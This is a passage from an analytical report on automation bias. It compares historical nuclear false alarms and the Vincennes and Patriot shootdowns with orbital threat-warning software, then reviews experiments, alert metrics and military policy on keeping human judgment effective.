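| November 1979 | Simulation on a live display | Under 6 minutes | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Launched fighters and a command aircraft |
| June 1980 | Faulty chip in the message equipment | A few minutes | Sensors showed nothing, and the numbers made no sense | Started bomber engines |
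| September 1983 | Satellites mistook sunlight for launches | About 5 minutes | Only five missiles | Reported a false alarm |
| July 1988 | Signal linked to the wrong aircraft, altitude misreported | About 4 minutes | Altitude data, route and flight schedule | Fired |
| March 2003 (Tornado) | Software misclassified an aircraft | About 1 minute | Little that the crew could see | Fired |

Access to independent evidence explains more of the difference than time pressure does, since Petrov and Rogers had similar amounts of time. In 1979 and 1980, the error entered after the sensors had collected their data, so the direct sensor feeds exposed it at once. An officer who could see only NORAD's finished product, as users of some fused data platforms see only a merged orbit, would have had much less reason to doubt it.

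Comparing warnings with expectations helped in some cases and did harm in others. The random numbers of June 1980 and the five missiles of 1983 did not look like the attack that officers had prepared for. The simulation of November 1979 was designed to look like that attack, and only the sensor data showed that it was not real. On the Vincennes, the crew was already in a battle and expected an air attack, so the comparison made a wrong report more believable.

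The available responses also differed. SAC crews could start their engines and shut them down again, while NORAD and the Pentagon went through a series of conferences before anyone would ask the president for a decision. A ship or battery crew that believes a missile or fighter is minutes away has fewer intermediate steps and may lose the chance to defend itself by waiting. By the cost-loss rule, the crew should act on weaker evidence than a nuclear commander would need, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

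Even the nuclear commanders' caution depended on policy. By the fall of 1979, the US war plan included a new option to launch missiles while under attack. Odom, then a White House military aide, objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough" for that, according to the National Security Archive (2019). A missile from the Soviet Union took about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less. Launching before impact would have left less of that time to check a warning.

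### How much the five cases can prove

No country launched a nuclear attack in 1979, 1980 or 1983, so doubting the warnings was correct every time. An officer who dismissed every warning unread would have been right as often as one who checked each warning carefully. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" even after everyone agreed that a burst of stray data was false. They asked whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack that followed such a burst, but the record does not show whether they could have.

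The 1988 and 2003 cases are famous because people died, while correct decisions to fire or hold fire attract little attention. The day before the Vincennes fired, another US ship, the Halsey, had warned away a possible Iranian F-14 without shooting. Nobody has assembled a full set of such encounters, so it is impossible to say how often crews wrongly trusted their equipment.

Luck may also have helped in the nuclear cases. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same false alarms could have ended worse during a crisis or alongside a real Soviet missile test. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed as if it might land in the United States, which led to a threat conference. If the faulty chip had failed during that exercise, the sensors would have shown real launches, and the comparison that exposed the error in June would have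 been less clear.

Officials disagreed about how serious the danger was. Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. Five years later, GAO told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be true if starting bomber engines counts as premature, but the senators also wanted to reassure the public, and GAO was pressing for improvements.

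Personal accounts are even less reliable. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, later described how Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom reported that other systems showed nothing. The story may combine two alarms. The National Security Archive dates it to November 9, 1979, which fits the exercise tape Gates mentions. But Gates also says Brzezinski asked whether SAC was launching its planes, while Brown reported that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved in November. The hour and the bombers fit June 3, 1980, better, and a later Archive posting quotes Odom as saying he had monitored that night's conference call.

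Official statements can be wrong too, especially early ones. Crowe first told the public that Flight 655 had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. The inquiry found that the plane was slower, climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The ship's recordings made that correction possible, but no comparable public recording exists for Petrov's bunker.

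Investigators of the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 could trace what independent sensors showed and when people noticed, so it is clear that direct access to those sensors helped people reject the warnings. Expectations plausibly influenced people in all five cases, but the evidence for this comes more from what they said afterward.

### Ding's case against blaming the operators

When the first findings on the Vincennes leaked, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the crew was at fault for misreading the radar data under pressure. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks such verdicts overlook earlier causes. He argues that how militaries buy and develop software often determines, years in advance, which mistakes operators will make.

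Ding mainly criticizes the waterfall model, in which developers fix the requirements first, then design, build and test the software in sequence. Users first try the software near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding expects this to cause accidents through confusing displays, developers' failure to anticipate how people will use the system, and known faults that remain because it is too late to fix them.

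Ding contrasts this with two older theories. According to normal accidents theory, accidents are inevitable in complex systems where one failure quickly leads to another. According to the theory of high-reliability organizations, good training, experience and a habit of learning from mistakes can prevent them. He says both concentrate on what happens after a military has started using a system and neglect the contractors who built it.

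The Vincennes case is good evidence for Ding's point. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, pushed for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but he lost the argument. During combat, operators had to compare altitudes at different times in their heads or on paper. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Even Crowe, who defended both the crew and Aegis, recommended studying a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large screens, which could not show altitude in real time.

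Ding also cites a government audit of Aegis testing. The auditors found many limitations, including tests at a land site where the system could not fire real missiles. They finished their interviews in March 1988, four months before the shootdown of Flight 655, so hindsight cannot have influenced those interviews.

The argument is at least as strong for Patriot. Testers had found that the system could mistake aircraft for radar-homing missiles, but the Army neither fixed the problem nor included it in operators' training. After the shootdowns, Army researchers set out to study how alert the operators were, but ended up reviewing 20 years of Patriot's development and warned against blaming the crews too much.

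NORAD's false alarms are a test of Ding's argument outside its main cases. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found no link between the alarms and the rules for buying government computers. It attributed the alarms to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. This is evidence against blaming procurement law, but it is compatible with Ding's argument about design. Developers had chosen a test message that looked like an attack warning and had not given NORAD a way to see the messages it sent. Operators might have objected to both choices if anyone had asked them early enough, but there is no record of whether anyone did.

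GAO found that the military had overruled NORAD on other matters. NORAD protested having to use standard computers that did not suit its work, and its three requests to move the program office closer to its headquarters failed. The auditors linked these decisions to delays and poor performance, not to the false alarms. One result was that NORAD tracked most of the more than 4,000 objects then in orbit with less accurate methods than planned.

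Ding's evidence is weaker on whether a different development process would have prevented the accidents. His three accident cases, which include the 2017 collision of the destroyer John S. McCain, all involved waterfall development. He contrasts them with flight-planning software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that continually revises its programs with users' help. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the unit fixed an outage within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that the operation lasted only 17 days and that a planning error would more likely have diverted an aircraft than caused a shootdown. Design flaws are also present every day a system runs, so they are better evidence that a mistake was likely than that it was unavoidable, and they cannot by themselves explain why a crew failed on a particular day.

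The argument is a reason to ask when operators first saw a piece of orbital software, as well as how they performed with it. The MACHINA researchers roughly followed the approach Ding favors by interviewing users before the scheduling system was finished.

### From missile warning to orbit

On October 3, 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the warning system falsely reported a missile launched from a submarine. Odom received a call at 4 a.m. He later told Brzezinski that the experience was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The software had misclassified a real object, and a threat score can likewise be wrong even when the tracking is accurate.

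Unless a missile is heading for a satellite, satellite operators rarely have to decide as quickly as Petrov or the Patriot crew did. But independent confirmation is generally weaker in orbit. NORAD had satellites and radars that detected different physical signs of the same missile, and both reported within minutes. A second report on a satellite may take hours and may not be independent. The absence of missiles on radar in 1980 was also strong evidence that there was no attack, whereas even a good second observation of an inspector satellite does not establish its purpose.

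Analysts also have no agreed picture of what an attack in orbit looks like, so a strange pattern doesn't clearly indicate either an attack or a false alarm. Petrov, by contrast, could dismiss a warning of five missiles because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds.

Missile warnings also provided quick feedback. If no missile arrived within about half an hour, the alarm had been false, and engineers could look for the cause. Threat scores seldom get such a clear test, so their developers have fewer failures to learn from.

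The way a label came to be accepted on the Vincennes is probably the most useful warning for orbital operations. One operator linked a stray signal to an aircraft, others repeated "F-14", and the captain heard it as an established fact. A threat score can lose its caveats in much the same way as it passes from software to an analyst and then to a commander. No study has measured how often this happens with orbital alerts, but commanders who see only the analyst's conclusion are in a similar position to Rogers, who relied on spoken reports while he watched the gunboats.

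No country is publicly known to have used armed force because of a false orbital alert. This is mildly reassuring, but automated threat scores are new, and governments keep much of their military activity in space secret. The public learned of the October 1979 call to Odom decades later, and a similar near miss over a satellite could remain classified for as long.

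## Procedures and displays meant to keep human judgment working

The sailor who reported that Flight 655 was descending should have had the correct altitude on his own screen. Better information is therefore only part of a remedy, because people must also look at it, take it in and act on it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people overlook contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence but follow the machine anyway. A clearer display may reduce the weak kind but does little to prevent the strong kind.

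The tests of remedies described here used students, online volunteers, Army aviators and a mixed group that included some people with military service. None used people who handle orbital warnings, so the results are a better guide to which remedies are worth trying than to how well they would work for those people.

### Judging before seeing the score

If an analyst writes down an assessment before seeing the threat score, the score cannot influence that assessment. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this idea online in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asking non-experts to judge whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI system was right 92.5 percent of the time. In the last of three experiments, 86 people did the task without advice, with advice beside the photographs, and with advice that appeared only if it contradicted an answer they had already given.

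| Share of all decisions | Advice shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer although the AI was right | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Wrong answer that matched the AI's mistake | 2.12% | 2.82% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

The difference in total errors was not statistically significant, and the other two experiments also found no overall gain from delaying advice. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delay reduces over-reliance but makes people reject more good advice. The table suggests the opposite on both counts. When people answered first, the researchers counted only 0.90 percent of decisions as over-reliance, leaving out another 1.92 percent in which people made the AI's mistake on their own and never saw its advice. But the 2.12 percent in the other column must also include people who would have made the same mistake unaided.

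Little evidence therefore suggests that answering first improves accuracy, and it doesn't help when the person and the machine make the same mistake. It can also make people stick to a poor first guess. When the AI correctly contradicted them, people kept their wrong answer 41 percent of the time. The stronger reason to answer first is to record whether the machine changed anyone's mind. At two minutes an alert, this would take 40 minutes of a shift with 20 alerts, so a unit might reserve it for alerts that could lead to an accusation or an attack.

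### Alarms that state how likely they are to be right

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, gave 60 students two jobs at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centered while looking for a person in drone photographs, and could see only one task at a time. An automated detector called out "Danger" or stayed silent. The students learned how accurate it was in one of three ways. These are the results for the less accurate of two detectors:

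| What students learned | Trusted silence without checking | Correct threat decisions | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% of alerts and 92% of silences are right | 84% | 86.0% | 10.97 |
| The detector is right 74% of the time | 47% | 84.1% | 10.58 |
| It catches 87% of threats and clears 69% of safe scenes | 38% | 85.1% | 9.93 |

All three descriptions fit the same detector. Students who knew how often it was right when it gave no warning were more likely to accept its silence without checking. They spent the time on the joystick task and were not significantly worse at finding threats. Across both detectors, the students with the lowest combined scores were those told how often the detector caught threats and how often it correctly cleared non-threats.

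Du and colleagues treat it as ideal to trust 92 percent of the system's silences because 92 percent of those silences were correct. Like Spain, they mistakenly assume that the best strategy is to trust a system as often as it is right. The combined scores are better evidence that the information helped.

Threats appeared in 30 percent of the trials. For rarer events, a detector's catch rate is an even worse guide to whether an alert is true. A maneuver flag should therefore show what share of similar past flags were correct. Tracking records could provide that figure for flags that report a change in orbit. Nobody has the base rate needed to calculate it for flags that report hostile intent, so the display should leave that figure blank.

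A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as "caution" and "warning." According to the review by Du and colleagues, people generally rely more on the higher levels, as they should. But the review also describes a sonar experiment in which showing the likelihood did not help people tell targets from noise.

Grading flags can also lead analysts to miss hostile maneuvers. Suppose the imaginary software described earlier, which flagged 99 hostile maneuvers and 9,999 harmless ones, gave its top grade to 70 of the hostile maneuvers and 100 of the harmless ones. About 41 percent of top-grade flags would then be true, compared with about 1 percent of all flags. But the other 29 hostile maneuvers would be among the 9,928 lower-grade flags, and an analyst who stopped opening those would miss them all.

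### Showing where an alert came from

An alert can list the sensors behind it, the time of the last observation and any conflicting source. This should make checking quicker, and the life-support students completed more of the necessary checks when checking was easy. The MACHINA operators also wanted to know how confident the system was, but every addition to a screen takes attention.

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested two automation displays with 24 rated Army aviators. The aviators handled several simulated flight tasks, and the automation offered to take some over when their workload rose. A "transparent" display showed what the automation was doing and why, while an "opaque" one left this out. The transparent display increased workload and did not significantly increase trust. Aviators understood the situation better with the opaque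 display.

Letting aviators decide whether to hand over a task helped more. They relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time watching it needlessly. Vogl and colleagues recommend showing explanations selectively or on demand. This study is the most relevant military test here, but it concerned automation that takes over tasks, and an analyst judging a warning may need more evidence on screen than a busy pilot.

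Explanations can also lead people to trust a machine more than they should. Kokje and colleagues cite studies in which people accepted more wrong advice when it came with an explanation, apparently because having one made the advice seem more reliable. A fluent paragraph about why a satellite looks hostile could have the same effect. Partial explanations may sometimes work better. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies, with 264 and 210 participants, in which they reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The participants were finding shortest paths and correcting text, tasks in which they could work out the rest themselves, whereas an analyst often can't work out a foreign satellite's purpose.

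*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes an Air Force Research Laboratory interface for supervising autonomous satellites. The team revised the interface after talking with Space Force personnel but left studies of its effectiveness for later.

On this evidence, a sensible alert would show the source, data age and any disagreement in one line, with longer explanations a click away. That line could still fail if it gives the age of the tracking data but not the age of the label classifying the satellite as a threat.

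### A second source and a second person

In theory, requiring a second source is the strongest of these remedies. In the earlier calculation, agreement from an independent source raised the chance of hostility from 1 percent to about 50 percent, while a copy of the first source did not change it. The rule therefore needs a check of where each report came from.

Requiring a second sensor to confirm a warning also takes time and can hide real events. If both sources observe every hostile maneuver and each detects 99 percent of them, the rule retains about 98 of every 100. If the second sensor can observe only 60 percent of the maneuvers in time, the rule retains about 59. A commander could reasonably require confirmation before accusing a government, but not before pointing another telescope at the satellite.

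A second person can serve the same purpose if they see the evidence before hearing the first analyst's conclusion. Otherwise, several people's judgments can provide little more evidence than one person's, as happened on the Vincennes.

### Test alerts, accountability and practice with errors

Supervisors can mix invented alerts with real ones to see which the analyst catches. Airport security does this with X-ray images of fake weapons. The method would supply some of the feedback that threat scores lack, especially if the tests included wrong labels and suspicious events with no alert at all. Learning much about one analyst takes many tests, though. At 95 percent confidence, an analyst who catches all 20 planted events could still have a true miss rate as high as 14 percent. Sixty catches in a row would lower that limit to about 5 percent.

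Planted alerts can be mistaken for real attacks. NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 began when a simulation reached live screens, so software must keep tests from spreading to other command posts. Frequent tests can also lead analysts to discount real warnings. If a supervisor plants one convincing attack a week and real attacks almost never happen, an analyst will correctly learn that a convincing attack is probably a test.

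Accountability gives people a reason to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The accuracy of an orbital threat judgment is often unknowable, so supervisors would have to review the analyst's reasoning instead, including what the analyst checked, what the contrary evidence was and why it did not change the conclusion. Jovchevski and colleagues propose software that prompts this kind of reflection or presents "defeaters," meaning reasons to doubt the machine's advice. Both deliberately slow the handling of every alert, including the correct ones. Accountability can also backfire if analysts expect blame only for overruling the software, because they then have a good reason never to overrule it.

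Practice with known machine errors has the best experimental support, but the results conflict. The life-support students were much less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis if they had already seen the aid fail. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) tested 28 adults, 11 with military service, who directed simulated drones to tornado survivors. The software's route suggestions switched between good and poor every three minutes. Participants read 81 percent of the sets of suggestions before responding. But when a mission began with poor suggestions, they rejected more of the good ones, an average of 2.68 compared with 2.05 when it began with good suggestions.

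The two results are compatible. The students' aid failed once and was otherwise reliable, while the drone software gave poor advice half the time, so it made more sense to distrust the drone software in general. Starting badly also made no measurable difference to how many survivors people found. Training should probably show analysts a specific error and its cause, such as two satellites swapping identities, and then let them see the software work properly.

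### Fatigue and teamwork

All these checks depend on someone being alert enough to do them. *Human Factors for Space Operators*, a 2025 paper by Stilwell, Quakenbush and colleagues for the nonprofit research organization MITRE, compares satellite monitoring with air traffic control, which also runs around the clock and mixes monotony with sudden pressure. The paper cites research showing that alertness dips between about three and five in the morning and again in the afternoon, and that monotonous or partly automated work causes more mental fatigue than intense work does.

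Stilwell and colleagues propose that companies manage fatigue as a risk to the organization instead of leaving it to each worker, and encourage people to report mistakes without fear of punishment. They also want operators in different countries to pool anonymous safety reports. The proposals are reasonable, but the paper does not test them on space operators. Its claim that satellites don't have accidents and "people fail on the ground" goes too far, because bad tracking, missing data and a faulty paging system have contributed to dangerous passes.

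Goldberg and Waltz, in *Bridging the Gap*, want space units to adopt crew resource management, the training airlines developed after poor cockpit communication caused crashes. It teaches crews to share information, divide work and challenge a superior who seems to be wrong. In one of their examples, a tired senior operator misjudges a late conjunction alert, and a junior colleague checks the trajectory and speaks up in time for a burn. They give no satellite or date, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't show that training would produce this result. They argue from psychology and experience in other fields, not from a trial with space operators. They acknowledge that some pilots found the first courses too theoretical, which is a reason to build the training around actual alerts.

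In *Strategy Development Pilot Study of Sleep-Restricted Operators Using Small Satellites with Displays*, Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues (2018) tested eight novices aged 20 to 26 at MIT on a task resembling satellite control. Each steered two small robotic satellites across a two-meter-square floor while avoiding simulated debris. They spent nine hours a night in bed for three nights before one session, and about four hours a night before the other. Some trials used a plain display, while others added collision warnings and the satellites' predicted positions three, six and nine seconds ahead.

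Neither sleep nor the display had a significant effect on its own. But people who were rested for their first session lasted longer in their second, averaging about 56 seconds compared with 43, even though they were then short of sleep. The better display also helped only this group judge which way the satellites were moving. Schneider and colleagues suggest that being rested helps people learn a complex task. With eight people and only 12 trials that ended without a collision, differences in individual skill could easily explain the pattern. The experiment is a reason to schedule training after normal sleep, which is easy to do, but it is weak evidence about how experienced controllers perform on night shifts.

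### Measuring people and machines together

To tell whether a remedy works, a unit has to measure both the software and the decisions people make with it. Five measures cover most of what the unit needs to know.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | True alerts divided by all alerts |
| Misses | Real events that the team failed to catch, divided by all real events |
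| Wrong advice followed | Correct first answers that people gave up for wrong advice, divided by all correct first answers that wrong advice contradicted |
| Right advice rejected | Wrong first answers that people kept despite right advice, divided by all wrong first answers that right advice contradicted |
| Time to decision | Time from alert to decision, for a typical case and for the slowest tenth |

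The third and fourth measures need a record of the person's first answer. Without one, agreement between a person and a machine can look like obedience or aversion, the problem that obscured the West Point results. The measures also have to appear together, because a unit can reduce misses by raising more false alarms, or decide faster by skipping checks.

Air traffic control offers a model for collecting such data from real work. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, matched computer records of 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what controllers said. These alerts warn that two aircraft may soon be too close. Controllers did not respond to 62 percent of the alerts in en route airspace and 44 percent of those near airports. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error.

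When the controllers responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67 percent of the time, although a simple count of responses would have made them look careless. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts were unnecessary, meaning that the alerts followed the software's rules but gave controllers no useful information. Adding the unanswered alerts to those that came after the controller had acted gives almost exactly this range. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) later estimated 62 and 44 percent in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, apparently by counting only the unanswered alerts. The same records can therefore produce very different nuisance rates, so a satellite operator should define a nuisance alert before counting.

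According to IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, a controller, pilot and aircraft need at least 20 seconds to respond to an alert, so researchers counted alerts that lasted less than that and ended without an error as nuisances. The satellite equivalent would be a warning that arrives too late to plan a burn.

The 2007 review recommended graded alerts and a "snooze" function that brings a silenced alert back if the danger grows. Both would suit orbital collision warnings, whose probabilities change from one message to the next. But the review drew its sample from alerts, so it could not count dangers that the software missed. The absence of errors also does not make it safe to ignore alerts. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2006) called for changes to these alert systems after 11 accidents raised doubts about whether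 controllers would detect and respond to imminent hazards. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* reports that when the agency later ran an eight-week simulation of shorter warning times, it still had no hard data on which to base a change.

To count missed threats, satellite operators would need records that do not depend on alerts, such as tracking data from after a pass, owners' logs of their burns, and records of planted events.

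### What the TraCSS test data can check

On March 18, 2026, the Office of Space Commerce released public test data for collision-screening software. *Conjunction Assessment Verification Data and Process* (Auman, Murphy and George, 2026) explains how to use the data. A company runs its software on predicted paths covering a week in January 2025 and compares the results with an answer key. Most of the objects come from the public catalog, but the designers added difficult cases, including maneuvering satellites, imaginary objects placed in their way and a capsule returning from an asteroid.

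The test checks whether software finds the same conjunctions as the key and calculates the same times, positions and uncertainties. The software and the key use the same predicted paths, so the test cannot show whether those paths were right. A program could match every answer and still issue a bad warning if its tracking data were poor. The key includes collision probabilities, but Auman and colleagues do not treat them as a main test because companies calculate them in different ways.

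The answer key is also the output of another program. Its developers expect it to find nearly all the conjunctions but cannot guarantee that it finds every one. The Office of Space Commerce's *Dataset for Conjunction Assessment Verification* adds that the data are not meant for live operations or for certifying a system. A company would be misusing the test if it advertised a perfect match with the key as proof that its warnings were safe.

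Researchers could build a test of human judgment from the data, although the data don't include people's responses or label a satellite's intent. The answer key marks conjunctions with diluted probabilities, so an experimenter could show controllers a mix of diluted and well-tracked cases and count how often they mistook the diluted ones for safe.

### One shift with the checks in place

In an invented example, an alert at 2:10 a.m. reports that a foreign satellite is approaching a military communications satellite. The two will be closest in 16 hours, and the last chance to begin a dodge is in 10 hours. The software hides its threat score at first. The analyst looks at the track and writes that the orbit probably changed, probably on purpose, and that nothing yet indicates hostility.

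The score then appears in the top grade. Beside it, the screen shows that tracking confirmed 18 of the last 20 similar orbit changes and that the share of hostile ones is unknown. Three reports support the alert, but the source line shows that all three used the same radar observations, now five hours old. The analyst counts them as one report and requests a telescope observation. Meanwhile, the satellite's controllers plan a small burn but do not send the commands. This takes little effort and lets them still move the satellite if needed.

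At 3:05, the telescope confirms the move but puts the closest approach at 40 kilometers instead of 12. A second analyst, who has not seen the score or the first assessment, examines the satellite's history. The software flagged the burn as unusual because it used only the past two weeks for comparison. Over six months, the satellite has made a similar burn about every two months. The second analyst judges the burn routine, while the first still finds its direction odd. They record the disagreement and schedule another observation for 6:00, after the period when both are likely to be least alert.

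The commander receives four separate statements: the orbit changed, the change looks deliberate, similar burns have happened before, and the purpose is unknown. After the 6:00 observation, the predicted pass is still wide, so the controllers cancel the avoidance burn. That evening, the satellite passes and keeps going. The unit records the orbit-change alert as true and the hostility alert as unresolved. It also records that the decision not to dodge took just under four hours.

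The checks took about an hour of the two analysts' time. They would not have suited an approach with 20 minutes' warning, because waiting for the telescope would have left no time to move. The controllers would have had to decide from the radar data alone, and a burn that used little fuel might have been justified. The procedure would also have failed if both analysts had made the same mistake as the software, for example by trusting a history that mixed up two satellites.

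### What policy requires

The Pentagon's main rule on this subject is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also calls for realistic testing, interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and training that covers what a system can and cannot do. It does not require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum time for a decision.

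The directive applies to weapon systems. A threat score that feeds a weapon could fall under it, but software that only advises an analyst generally would not, even if a commander later used that advice to justify an attack.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers more of the warning chain because it includes decision-support software. It calls on states to train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits, make judgments that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. It also calls for rigorous testing and for safeguards that let people detect and stop unintended behavior. Dozens of countries have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding.

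Neither document specifies how much practice is enough, how many wrong alerts a trained analyst should catch or how to measure that. A military unit could meet the training requirement with either a lecture on automation bias or months of practice on realistic errors. Neither document covers commercial satellite operators, who receive most collision warnings. Stilwell and colleagues note that the United Nations' guidelines for the long-term sustainability of space encourage responsible operations but set no common standard for managing operators' fatigue or reporting their mistakes.
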